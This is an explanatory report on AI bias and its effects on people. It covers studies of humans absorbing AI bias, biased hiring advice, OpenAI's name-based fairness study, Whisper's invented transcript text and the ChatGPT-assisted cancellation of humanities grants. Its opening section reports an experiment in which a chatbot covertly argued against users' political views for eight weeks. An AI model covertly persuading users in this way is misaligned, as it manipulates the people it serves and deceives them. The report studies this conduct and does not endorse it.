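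In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot to test whether covert persuasion changes people's political views. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. For the next eight weeks, it argued against some participants' opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The others used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

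The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In terms of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion produced a shift of about 1 percentage point, which chance could easily explain, and the open conversation produced a shift of about 21 points.

One reason for the weak effect is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app, 40 percent of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned it. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it typically wrote about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

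Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Some participants also seem to have noticed the bias, since the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was less willing to keep using it. This is encouraging because most users of the Cornell autocomplete noticed nothing.

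The result is less reassuring about biased history, because a chatbot with a slanted view of strikes can pass it on when someone asks about them, even if it never raises the subject. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 5.75 percent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A slant on these subjects would seldom matter for most users, but a pupil who does all her history homework with a chatbot would encounter it much more often.

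### Absorbing bias from a machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people that tested whether people learn a bias from AI and then apply it on their own. In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65 percent of the time.

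The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. Suppose 53 of every 100 training answers are "sad" and nothing in the faces predicts which ones. A model that always answers "sad" will match 53 of the answers, while one that answers "sad" at random 53 percent of the time will match only about 50, since 0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50. Training rewards matches, so it pushes the model toward always giving the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training a model on random answers with the same slight bias toward "sad", and it answered "sad" every time.

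A new group of 50 people then judged the faces, saw the AI's answer and had a chance to change their own. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer about a third of the time. The initial answers they gave each time, before seeing the AI's, also shifted during the experiment, from 49.9 percent "more sad" before they had seen any of the AI's answers to 61.4 percent in the last round.

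People who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's didn't become more biased. Those who saw the AI's answers but thought they came from a person ended at 55.3 percent. The AI's influence therefore came partly from its answers, which were more consistently biased than people's, and partly from its reputation.

Accurate AI can also improve people's judgment. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. This increase was less than a tenth of the algorithm's bias, but people underestimated how much it influenced them.

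### Pictures of financial managers

In the most relevant of their experiments, Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photos of a financial manager, and 85 percent of the results showed White men. They then showed participants photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager.

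Participants initially chose the White man 32.4 percent of the time. After repeatedly seeing sets of three Stable Diffusion images, each set for a second and a half, they chose him 38.2 percent of the time. The figure for Asian women fell from 20.2 to 17.1 percent. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the choice of White men didn't rise.

This is some of the best evidence that stereotyped images can change what people believe about a group, which much of the literature on representational harm assumes. But participants were asked who probably has the job, not who would be good at it. Someone who assumed the images reflected the real workforce had a reason to change their answer, although the assumption was wrong. The researchers also didn't test how long the change lasted.

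Biased output can also weaken stereotypes. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports an experiment in which people chose personality traits for men and women using descriptions by GPT-3.5. Descriptions that fit gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped, while descriptions that challenged stereotypes reversed the pattern.

### Choosing candidates with biased advice

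When biased output changes a hiring decision rather than only a belief, someone can miss out on a job. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the version. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two men from one racial group and one from the other.

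The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which let them control the bias. They based the moderate level of bias on three embedding models that had favored White names in an earlier audit. At the severe level, the AI recommended every candidate of one group and none of the other. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favored the White candidates for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | AI favored White candidates | Participants favored White candidates |
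|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased toward White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased toward the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased toward the other group | 0% | 9% |

Without biased advice, participants treated the groups almost equally. With moderately biased advice, they copied the bias almost exactly, whichever group it favored. They resisted only when the bias was severe, and then in only about one case in ten, or about one in seven for low-status jobs.

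Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, a severe bias that matched common stereotypes, such as one toward White candidates for high-status jobs, changed choices by only 4 percentage points on average. A severe bias that contradicted those stereotypes changed their choices by 49 points. They apparently didn't recognize discrimination when it was unfamiliar. This matters because many recent models favor Black candidates and women in hiring tests, which few recruiters would expect.

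Participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before they saw the résumés were up to 13 percentage points more likely to make choices that went against stereotypes. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this result is a weak basis for a training program. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

The design made it easy to follow the AI, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good and participants lost nothing by using its advice as a tiebreaker. The experiment doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate because an AI recommended it. But close decisions are common in hiring, and a small bias is most likely to matter in those decisions.

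### Paid participants and hypothetical jobs

Most of these experiments used paid participants who had nothing at stake. Wilson and colleagues paid theirs $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and their choices did not affect whether anyone got or lost a job. Recruiters who have to work with the people they hire have more reason to think carefully, but they may also have hundreds of files to read and months of experience that have taught them to trust the software. It is therefore unclear whether real recruiters would follow biased advice more or less often than the participants did.

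Exposure was usually short, and few researchers checked whether the effects lasted. The Cornell team doesn't know whether the shift in opinion lasts for weeks. Velez and colleagues did check, in an additional experiment in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. A single conversation with the praising chatbot shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

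The eight-week experiment gives good reason to expect biased output to affect opinions less in everyday life than in a survey. It gives much weaker reason to expect smaller effects on hiring, because chatbot users seldom discuss basic income, while a recruiter with screening software may see a recommendation on every application.

### Does human review prevent discrimination?

Employers and regulators often present human review as a safeguard against biased AI. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without it. A human reviewer can consider unusual circumstances, take responsibility for a decision and give reasons that an applicant can challenge. The participants chose fairly without AI, which suggests that people can also add a less biased judgment, but they largely stopped using that judgment once they saw an AI recommendation.

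One possible remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice. Mor Naaman, one of the Cornell researchers, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Glickman and Sharot's results suggest that this would help, since people kept their first answer in about two-thirds of their disagreements with the AI. But it would not be enough over time, because those first answers gradually became more biased too. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had biased AI help with a simulated medical diagnosis kept making the same errors without it.

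A more basic problem is that reviewers see individual files, while discrimination often appears only across many of them. A reviewer could examine every rejection caused by GPT-3.5's bias toward White names and find a plausible reason for each, especially if the software supplied one. The same problem can arise outside hiring, as when US officials adopted ChatGPT's rationales for cancelling humanities grants.

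Human review is therefore a weak protection against biases of the size that audits usually find, though it may stop some glaring ones. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argue that regulation has neglected AI's effect on people's ability to make their own decisions. Requiring a person to sign off on decisions does little to reduce that effect. An employer could measure it by hiding the AI's recommendation on a random sample of applications and comparing reviewers' decisions with and without it. If Black and White applicants fared equally well when the recommendation was hidden but not when it was shown, the reviewers would be passing on the software's bias.

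## Evidence from systems in real use

ChatGPT often has a user's name, because people include it in emails they want help with and the software can store it for later conversations. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) examined whether the name changes the answers, using millions of real requests. The full version of the study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, appeared in 2025. The study tested how a chatbot treats the person using it, whereas most audits test decisions about someone else, such as an applicant or a patient.

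### The same request from John and Amanda

OpenAI ran a study similar to a paired audit, but with requests from real users. It compared a model's answers to the same request under names that suggest different sexes or ethnic groups, such as John and Amanda. Because the model's answers also vary at random, the researchers looked for differences beyond what chance would produce.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. They had another model, GPT-4o, analyze them and report only overall patterns, including how often a difference between two answers reflected a harmful stereotype. To check GPT-4o's ratings, they also had people rate a set of public conversations. The human ratings matched GPT-4o's more than 90 percent of the time for gender stereotypes, but less often for racial ones.

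The answers were equally accurate whatever the name. GPT-4o classified about 0.1 percent of cases overall as showing harmful stereotypes, and up to about 1 percent in some subject areas with older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate. Most differences between answers were harmless, such as a slightly different greeting.

Stereotypes were most common in long, open-ended answers, especially when users asked for a story. A request for a story leaves the characters, their jobs and the plot to the model, so the answer is more likely to include a stereotype than a fix for a spreadsheet formula is. Some differences were a matter of taste. For example, users with female names got more stories with female protagonists, which some of them may have liked.

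GPT-4o found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes. Its judgments about race also agreed less with people's judgments, so it may have missed more of the racial stereotypes.

### One in a thousand

Even a rate of 0.1 percent can mean many stereotyped answers. If ChatGPT answered 50 million requests a day from people whose names it has, it would give 50,000 stereotyped answers a day, or about 18 million a year. Someone who made ten requests a day would get about four of them a year.

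Most of these answers would do little damage, such as a bedtime story about a nurse for a girl and one about a pilot for her brother. Career advice matters more. If one in 100 of the stereotyped answers gave career advice, 500 people a day would get advice shaped by their sex or race. OpenAI accepts that individual users are unlikely to notice these patterns and that even rare ones could be harmful in aggregate.

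The figure covers only what a model can infer from a name. The study focused on English, two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. A user's African American English is a different cue, and in recent tests it has produced much clearer bias than names have.

OpenAI has since made the method part of its standard evaluations. Its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 describes a test with more than 600 prompts, chosen because they had produced a lot of bias in an older model. The user gives a typically male or female name and makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the rate in normal use.

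| Model | Estimated difference in biased answers between male and female names |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.12% |

These estimates are about ten times the 2024 figure, but the bias hasn't necessarily grown, because the two tests use different prompts and dividing by ten is a crude adjustment. The table does suggest that OpenAI made little progress on this measure between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

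### A company studying its own product

OpenAI had the best data for this research, since no outsider could have run the test on millions of private conversations, but it also had an interest in the result. It decided what counted as a harmful stereotype and used its own model as the judge, which may have the same blind spots as the models it rated. In 2025 the company estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT answers showed political bias. According to The Decoder, that figure also reflects OpenAI's internal definitions.

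The name study still deserves to be taken seriously because OpenAI disclosed the weaker agreement on race and published the instructions it gave the models so that others could run similar experiments. Outsiders can't repeat the test on private conversations, but an independent auditor could define what counts as a harmful stereotype. OpenAI could then apply that definition and give the auditor only the totals.

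### Interviews by an AI voice agent

Real use has also produced evidence that AI can reduce unequal treatment. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned real job applicants to interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or their choice of the two. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions supplied the AI agent, and the jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines.

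The firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment. The main results compare the 53,660 applicants who had no choice of interviewer. The AI only conducted interviews, while human recruiters evaluated the interviews and a standardized test and decided whom to hire.

Applicants interviewed by AI received 12 percent more job offers than the same number interviewed by humans, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), which reprints the paper's abstract, adds that 18 percent more applicants started work and 17 percent more were still there after 30 days. Those two increases are nearly equal, so people hired after AI interviews seem to have stayed about as often as those hired after human interviews.

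In a revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. They concluded from the transcripts that the AI's interviews were more structured and consistent but still adapted to individual applicants. Consistency matters for fairness because an applicant's chances should not depend on which recruiter conducts the interview. For example, a hurried recruiter might never ask the question that would let an applicant mention two years at a call center.

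In a survey of the applicants, reports of gender discrimination were half as common after AI interviews as after human ones, Jabarian told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. This is encouraging evidence about how people felt during the interview, but weaker evidence about hiring, because applicants can't see whether equally good men and women got offers at the same rate. Some may also have been slower to suspect a machine of sexism than to suspect a person.

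According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical glitches disrupted about 7 percent of the AI's interviews, applicants found it much less natural, and recruiters took about twice as long to review its notes. The results come from one firm and one kind of job. They don't show that AI would rank résumés fairly, which is a different task from interviewing applicants for a human who makes the decision.

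### Sentences nobody spoke

An AI interviewer has to recognize speech, and speech recognition works better for some people than for others. Whisper, a speech-to-text model OpenAI released in September 2022, writes a transcript token by token, much as a language model writes an answer. It is usually accurate, but it sometimes keeps generating text after the speaker has stopped.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in 13,140 short clips from recorded research interviews. The speakers talked about their lives, described pictures or retold fairy tales. About 40 percent of the clips came from people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke. The rest came from a comparison group.

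Invented text usually changes from one run to the next, so the researchers ran the clips through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They looked for pairs of transcripts that differed and were longer than what the speaker had said. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter." Whisper added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl to the first transcript, and about dipping sticks in egg wash to the second.

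The researchers checked the results by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4 percent. The true rate may have been higher, because the method would miss a sentence that Whisper invented in the same words both times. The researchers classed 38 percent of the inventions as harmful and divided these into three categories: violent, sexual or stereotyped content; false associations; and false authority.

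| What the speaker was describing | What Whisper added | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A boy taking an umbrella | "he killed a number of people" | Violence |
| A wife who made a doctor's appointment | "What kind of handicap did she have?" | False association (health) |
| Cinderella dancing with the prince | "Thank you for watching!" | False authority |

Whisper invented text more often for people with aphasia, who tend to pause for longer. Their clips averaged 15.5 seconds and 12 words, compared with 7.8 seconds and 16 words for the comparison group. During a long silence the model has no speech to transcribe, so it may insert phrases common in its training data, such as thanks to viewers, which presumably come from video captions.

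Whisper has no information about speakers' diagnoses and treats every silence the same way, so its tendency to invent more text for people who pause longer resembles disparate impact more than disparate treatment. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, other widely used speech-to-text tools did not have this fault, so the disadvantage is avoidable.

### Was any patient harmed?

Koenecke and colleagues list possible consequences, such as a medical record with drugs that nobody prescribed or a court transcript with words the defendant never said. They show that the tool made errors with real people's speech, but not that anyone relied on those errors or that an invented sentence injured a patient or led to a wrongful conviction.

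The error rate is still high enough to worry about. A 15-minute medical appointment contains 90 ten-second clips. If 1.4 percent of clips produce invented text, transcripts of such appointments would average 1.3 inventions each, with about one harmful invention for every two appointments. This is a rough illustration, because Whisper may behave differently on continuous recordings and the rate comes from the 2023 version.

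A doctor who reviewed the transcript the same day would delete a sentence about killing people but might miss an invented allergy. If the clinic had deleted the recording, nobody could later check the transcript against it. A patient who then got the wrong drug would probably blame the doctor, so such an injury could have happened without anyone connecting it to Whisper.

### What has changed in Whisper

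Researchers have found ways to reduce the problem. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) presents a modified version of Whisper that determines more precisely when each word begins and ends. On the recordings where Koenecke's team had found invented text, the modified version invented nothing harmful, although it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. Its developers remove most of the remaining errors by deleting any text that the model timed at less than a twentieth of a second.

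*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) takes a simpler approach and lists the phrases Whisper most often invents, so that software can remove them. This should work for stock phrases such as thanks to viewers, but it can't catch a sentence Whisper has never produced before, and it might delete a "thank you" that a patient really said.

The fault persists in versions of Whisper that people still use. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3 percent of clips that contained no speech. That figure isn't comparable with the 1.4 percent, which came from clips of people talking. Much of the invented text was fairly harmless, including fillers, applause markers and animal noises.

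Other systems can inherit Whisper's tendency to hallucinate. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that developers trained models such as Distil-Whisper on Whisper's transcripts and that most speech recognition products still run on Whisper. A hospital that buys a transcription service may not know which model it uses, so a fix by one developer doesn't necessarily protect the hospital's patients.

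### Why there is so little evidence from real use

All of this research depended on unusual access. OpenAI had its users' conversations, a recruitment firm let economists randomize its applicants, and Koenecke's team had recordings with reliable human transcripts. Researchers studying hiring software seldom have such access, because vendors and their customers hold the applications, scores and decisions. These companies also have a reason to keep the data private, since any gap they measured between groups could be used against them in court. Some information about Workday's software became public only because applicants sued.

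*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues for more disclosure instead of a fixed target such as the four-fifths rule. Developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the paper calls for information about the setting, the companies involved and how the system behaves under different designs and inputs. That information would be useful in hiring, where one audit found that adding a company description to the prompt created large gaps. But a rejected applicant would not learn what happened to her application from disclosure to regulators or researchers alone.

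Rejected applicants rarely learn that an employer used a model. The applicants in the Philippines could report discrimination because they had spoken to the interviewer, but someone whose résumé a model ranks 150th has no interaction to describe in a survey.

Incident databases mostly collect what journalists notice, so they don't show how common different faults are. Nearly all the reports in the AI Incident Database's entry on the Gemini pictures, for example, come from the press. Suppose AI systems have ten absurd faults and 1,000 subtle ones in a year, and journalists report half of the absurd faults but only one in 1,000 of the subtle ones. A database of those reports would contain five absurd faults and one subtle one, although the subtle ones were 100 times as common.

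The database's report on Whisper's invented sentences describes the researchers' study rather than a patient's complaint. Some of the invented sentences were also violent enough to be newsworthy. A transcript that changed "no allergies" to "known allergies" would be more dangerous but much less likely to make the news.

Hiring vendors could adapt OpenAI's method to look for bias that is hard to notice. A vendor could take a random sample of real applications, rerun each through its software under a different applicant name, and publish only the totals. The applications would never leave the company, and the results would reflect the prompts and job descriptions that employers use.

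## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In the best-documented case so far, scholars who had lost research grants used a lawsuit to obtain the spreadsheets in which a US official had collected ChatGPT's reasons for cancelling the grants. Lawsuits can force organizations to hand over records like these, which researchers rarely see.

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an agency Congress created in 1965 to support work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. On May 7, 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that no law authorized them. She relied on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, and decided the case without a trial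 because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered.

### Three weeks in the spring of 2025

NEH normally chooses its grants slowly. Panels of experts review the applications, staff make recommendations, a council with 26 private citizens advises, and the agency's chair decides. NEH had almost never cancelled a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations, and those involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

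In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff went through the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

On March 12, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created that January, met the agency's leaders. Fox and Cavanaugh were both in their twenties and had no experience in government, managing grants or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "equality", and had made lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the agency a list of 1,295 "Biden Grants" with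 about $322 million still unspent, and wrote that this money "can presumably be clawed back".

Fox then looked for reasons to cancel grants that the staff had rated not applicable. He submitted each grant's short description to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. He didn't define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, published the exhibits, which include a spreadsheet of 1,162 descriptions that Fox submitted this way (ACLS, 2026).

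Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the applications. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale". According to ACLS, he combined these grants with the ones the staff had flagged, all of which he marked simply as DEI.

Nobody told Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, that the explanations came from ChatGPT. On April 1 he asked Fox to spare the grants whose rationale made clear they had no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. Fox sent the cancellation letters under McDonald's name, from an email address outside the agency.

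DOGE's final lists contained about 1,477 grants to cancel. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein.

### How the question produced its answers

Because the question included the words "at all", even a minor link to DEI was enough. One grant was for recovering damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, using photographs of the pages taken at many wavelengths of light. According to its description, the project would give insight into "Jewish thought from two thousand years ago". ChatGPT classified the project as DEI in a single sentence that linked it to Jewish thought.

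The table gives six more projects that ChatGPT classified as DEI. The last column is a guess at what prompted the answer.

| Project | Reason in ChatGPT's answer | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| An anthology of short fiction by Soviet Jewish writers | It "explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust" | A minority group |
| *My Underground Mother*, a film about Jewish women's slave labor in the Holocaust | It "addresses gender-based violence and overlooked histories" | Women and a minority group |
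| A whaling museum's new pavilion | "an inclusive and impactful experience" | The applicant's own word "inclusive" |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | "preserving and celebrating" its architecture and culture | The culture of any group |
| Digitizing old Boston Pops concert broadcasts | "sharing valuable cultural heritage" | Culture in general |
| A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes | Industry influence on city officials, followed by "#DEI" | None apparent |

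The whaling museum probably chose its wording deliberately. Congress told NEH to support work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American culture, and to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. Applicants who knew this had a good reason to call their projects inclusive, but Fox's question made that wording count against them.

The required format made matters worse. A chatbot generates its answer one token at a time, so it wrote "Yes" first and then only needed an explanation that fit. A model that reasons before it answers would be less prone to this fault, but McMahon doesn't identify the version Fox used. The limit of 120 characters, about 20 words, also left hardly any room to say that the connection was slight.

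A narrower question would probably have produced very different lists. The government told the court that one of its aims was "eliminating preferential treatment." Fox could have asked ChatGPT whether a grant paid for selecting people by race or sex, and ChatGPT would presumably have answered "No" for the Moses manuscripts and the Holocaust anthology.

The loose wording of Fox's question is enough to explain the results. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may instead have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. Chatbots do tend to go along with their users, but Fox's question didn't reveal which answer he hoped for, and ChatGPT answered "No" to at least some descriptions.

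### What the grantees lost

According to their complaint, several plaintiffs had planned a year around their grants. The philosopher Katalin Balog's $60,000 fellowship required her to take leave from teaching, and the government cancelled the fellowship partway through. Benjamin Holtzman, a historian writing about resistance to white supremacist groups, could not teach under the terms of his grant and had no other income. Lee Jasperse lost an entire fellowship because it depended on $30,000 from NEH.

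The cancellations also ended funding for work on atrocities, including a study of deaths in the boarding schools to which the US government sent Native American children, a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and a film about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War. Cancelling the grants did not falsify history, and the scholars remained free to publish. But some of the work is urgent. A film about Nazi slave labor relies on testimony from survivors, who may die before its makers find other money.

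The letters mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. The main reason given in one version was that NEH was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda". The Boston Symphony Orchestra could not have learned from such a letter that a chatbot had classified its concert tapes as DEI, so it could not object that the classification was absurd.

The use of ChatGPT became known only because grantees and scholarly associations sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the full record, and none concerned keyword searches or AI. In December 2025 McMahon ordered a proper search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. When the plaintiffs posted videos of the officials' testimony, the government asked McMahon to order them removed. McMahon had the videos taken down while considering the request, then denied it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American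 Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

### Free speech and legal authority

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds, the first of which was free speech. A government can choose its own message, but when it funds other people's speech, it can't withdraw the money because it dislikes their viewpoint. McMahon found that NEH grants fund private speech, since the scholars own what they write and the grant terms include a disclaimer that the work doesn't necessarily represent the agency's views.

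The government replied that it need not pay for every kind of speech. McMahon accepted that Congress may limit how public money is used, but Congress had set no such limit here and had told NEH to support much of what DOGE cancelled. McMahon also held that cancelling grants because the Biden administration had awarded them punished the recipients for a perceived political association.

The court also ruled that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants, because Congress gave that power to NEH's chair. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but he had written the opposite in an email and couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was purely advisory. This part of the ruling doesn't depend on the use of AI, because the cancellations would have been unauthorized even if Fox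 had read every application himself.

### Equal protection and the subject of a grant

The remaining ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unequal treatment by race and similar characteristics. Courts uphold a classification by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A classification by sex must be substantially related to an important objective. For most other distinctions, a rational connection to a legitimate aim is enough. The government argued that this last, more lenient test applied because it had not classified grants by protected characteristics.

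McMahon found explicit classifications both in Fox's search terms, which included "Indigenous", "Immigrant" and "Homosexual", and in ChatGPT's explanations. McMahon concluded that in hundreds of cases ChatGPT had classified a grant as DEI solely because it involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait.

Fox defended these answers under oath. Asked why the film about the Colfax Massacre was DEI, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race." He considered the film about slave labor DEI because it focused on Jewish culture and the voices of women within it. He also testified that he had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI wouldn't discriminate by race.

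Two projects about veterans made the difference in treatment especially clear. One was a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, which ChatGPT classified as DEI because the series recognized their contributions. The other was a program in which veterans and serving members of the military would read literature about war, with separate forums where residents of West Texas would do the same. ChatGPT answered "No" when classifying that program as DEI or not, because it "focuses on veterans".

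Since the classifications were explicit, McMahon didn't have to find that Fox was hostile to any group, or to compare how often different groups lost grants. Employment lawyers call explicit classification disparate treatment, as opposed to disparate impact. McMahon added that the cancellations would fail even the lenient test. The government claimed to be promoting merit and reducing waste, but a project's connection to a race or religion measures neither, and DOGE had not compared the merit of any projects.

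This part of the ruling still seems the most open to challenge. Fox sorted grants by who they were about, not by who received them, so a white historian of slavery could lose a grant while a Black scholar editing Isaac Newton's papers might keep one. McMahon quotes a Supreme Court statement about treating a person unequally because of "his or her race", which is hard to apply to a project's subject. McMahon in effect answers that treating the history of Black Americans or Jews as a sign of waste implies that these groups deserve less. That is a reasonable view of what equality requires, but an appeals court could see only a free speech problem.

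The scholars lost money, whatever their race or religion, while the groups whose past they were studying lost some of the public attention that history would have received, which is closer to representational harm.

The explanation a chatbot gives after its answer is not reliable evidence of what produced the answer. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the model's explanations never mentioned race, even when race had changed the decision. To find out whether the words "Chinese American" caused the "Yes", someone would have to remove them and resubmit the description. McMahon didn't need such a test because Fox had adopted the explanations as his own reasons.

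### "The devil made me do it"

The government also argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, not its own. McMahon compared this argument to a Flip Wilson character's excuse that the devil had made her do it. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so McMahon saw "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT". She added that lawyers whose briefs cite cases invented by AI could offer the same excuse.

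Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but that defense is weak without evidence that he checked them. Neither he nor the government could point to a case in which he had reviewed a rationale, disagreed with it and spared the grant.

This doesn't prove that Fox never read the answers. He may have trusted ChatGPT too much, as people in experiments often trust biased advice, or he may have read the answers and not wanted to find exceptions. His testimony supports the second explanation for at least the films about Colfax and slave labor, since he still agreed with ChatGPT about both.

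Someone who knew the field could easily have caught the worst errors. ChatGPT had linked a grant for digitizing old books with movable flaps to "inclusivity in digitization efforts". When the plaintiffs' lawyers showed McDonald this rationale, he testified that it "mischaracterizes the grant".

Under McMahon's principle, classifications produced by AI become the government's own once officials adopt them. This is sensible, because otherwise an agency could evade constitutional limits by having a chatbot make a forbidden decision. But the principle concerns officials who wrote their own question for a general-purpose tool. It doesn't settle who is responsible when a private employer buys screening software from a company such as Workday.

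### What the order requires

McMahon declared the cancellations void and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. The government must withdraw the letters and notify everyone affected. It can't use the cancellations to justify spending the money on something else, or cancel the same grants again on similar grounds. The order covers the whole class of affected grantees, not only those who sued.

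The Authors Guild, another plaintiff, described the order as requiring the government to "restore all affected grants". The order restores the grants' legal status, but it doesn't require immediate payment or decide whether anyone has a contractual right to the money. A scholar whose grant is valid again may therefore still have to wait for payment or sue for it in a different court.

The government appealed on July 6, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which follows the case to late August, mentions no stay of the order. On August 5, McMahon told the government to hold back 2.5 percent of the grant money in case the plaintiffs' lawyers are entitled to fees from it. The lawyers had asked for 15 percent.

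The government's argument that the case was heard in the wrong court may be stronger than its argument about discrimination. Claims for money owed under a government contract generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims. In 2025, the Supreme Court relied on that principle when it temporarily blocked lower-court orders in two other disputes over cancelled grants. McMahon found those cases different because the NEH grantees relied on the Constitution and didn't ask for payment. If the appeals court disagreed, it could overturn the ruling without deciding whether anyone had discriminated.

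In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about DEI-related cuts to University of California researchers' grants, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. This doesn't decide the NEH appeal, because declining to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits.

### Would the same grants have been cut without ChatGPT?

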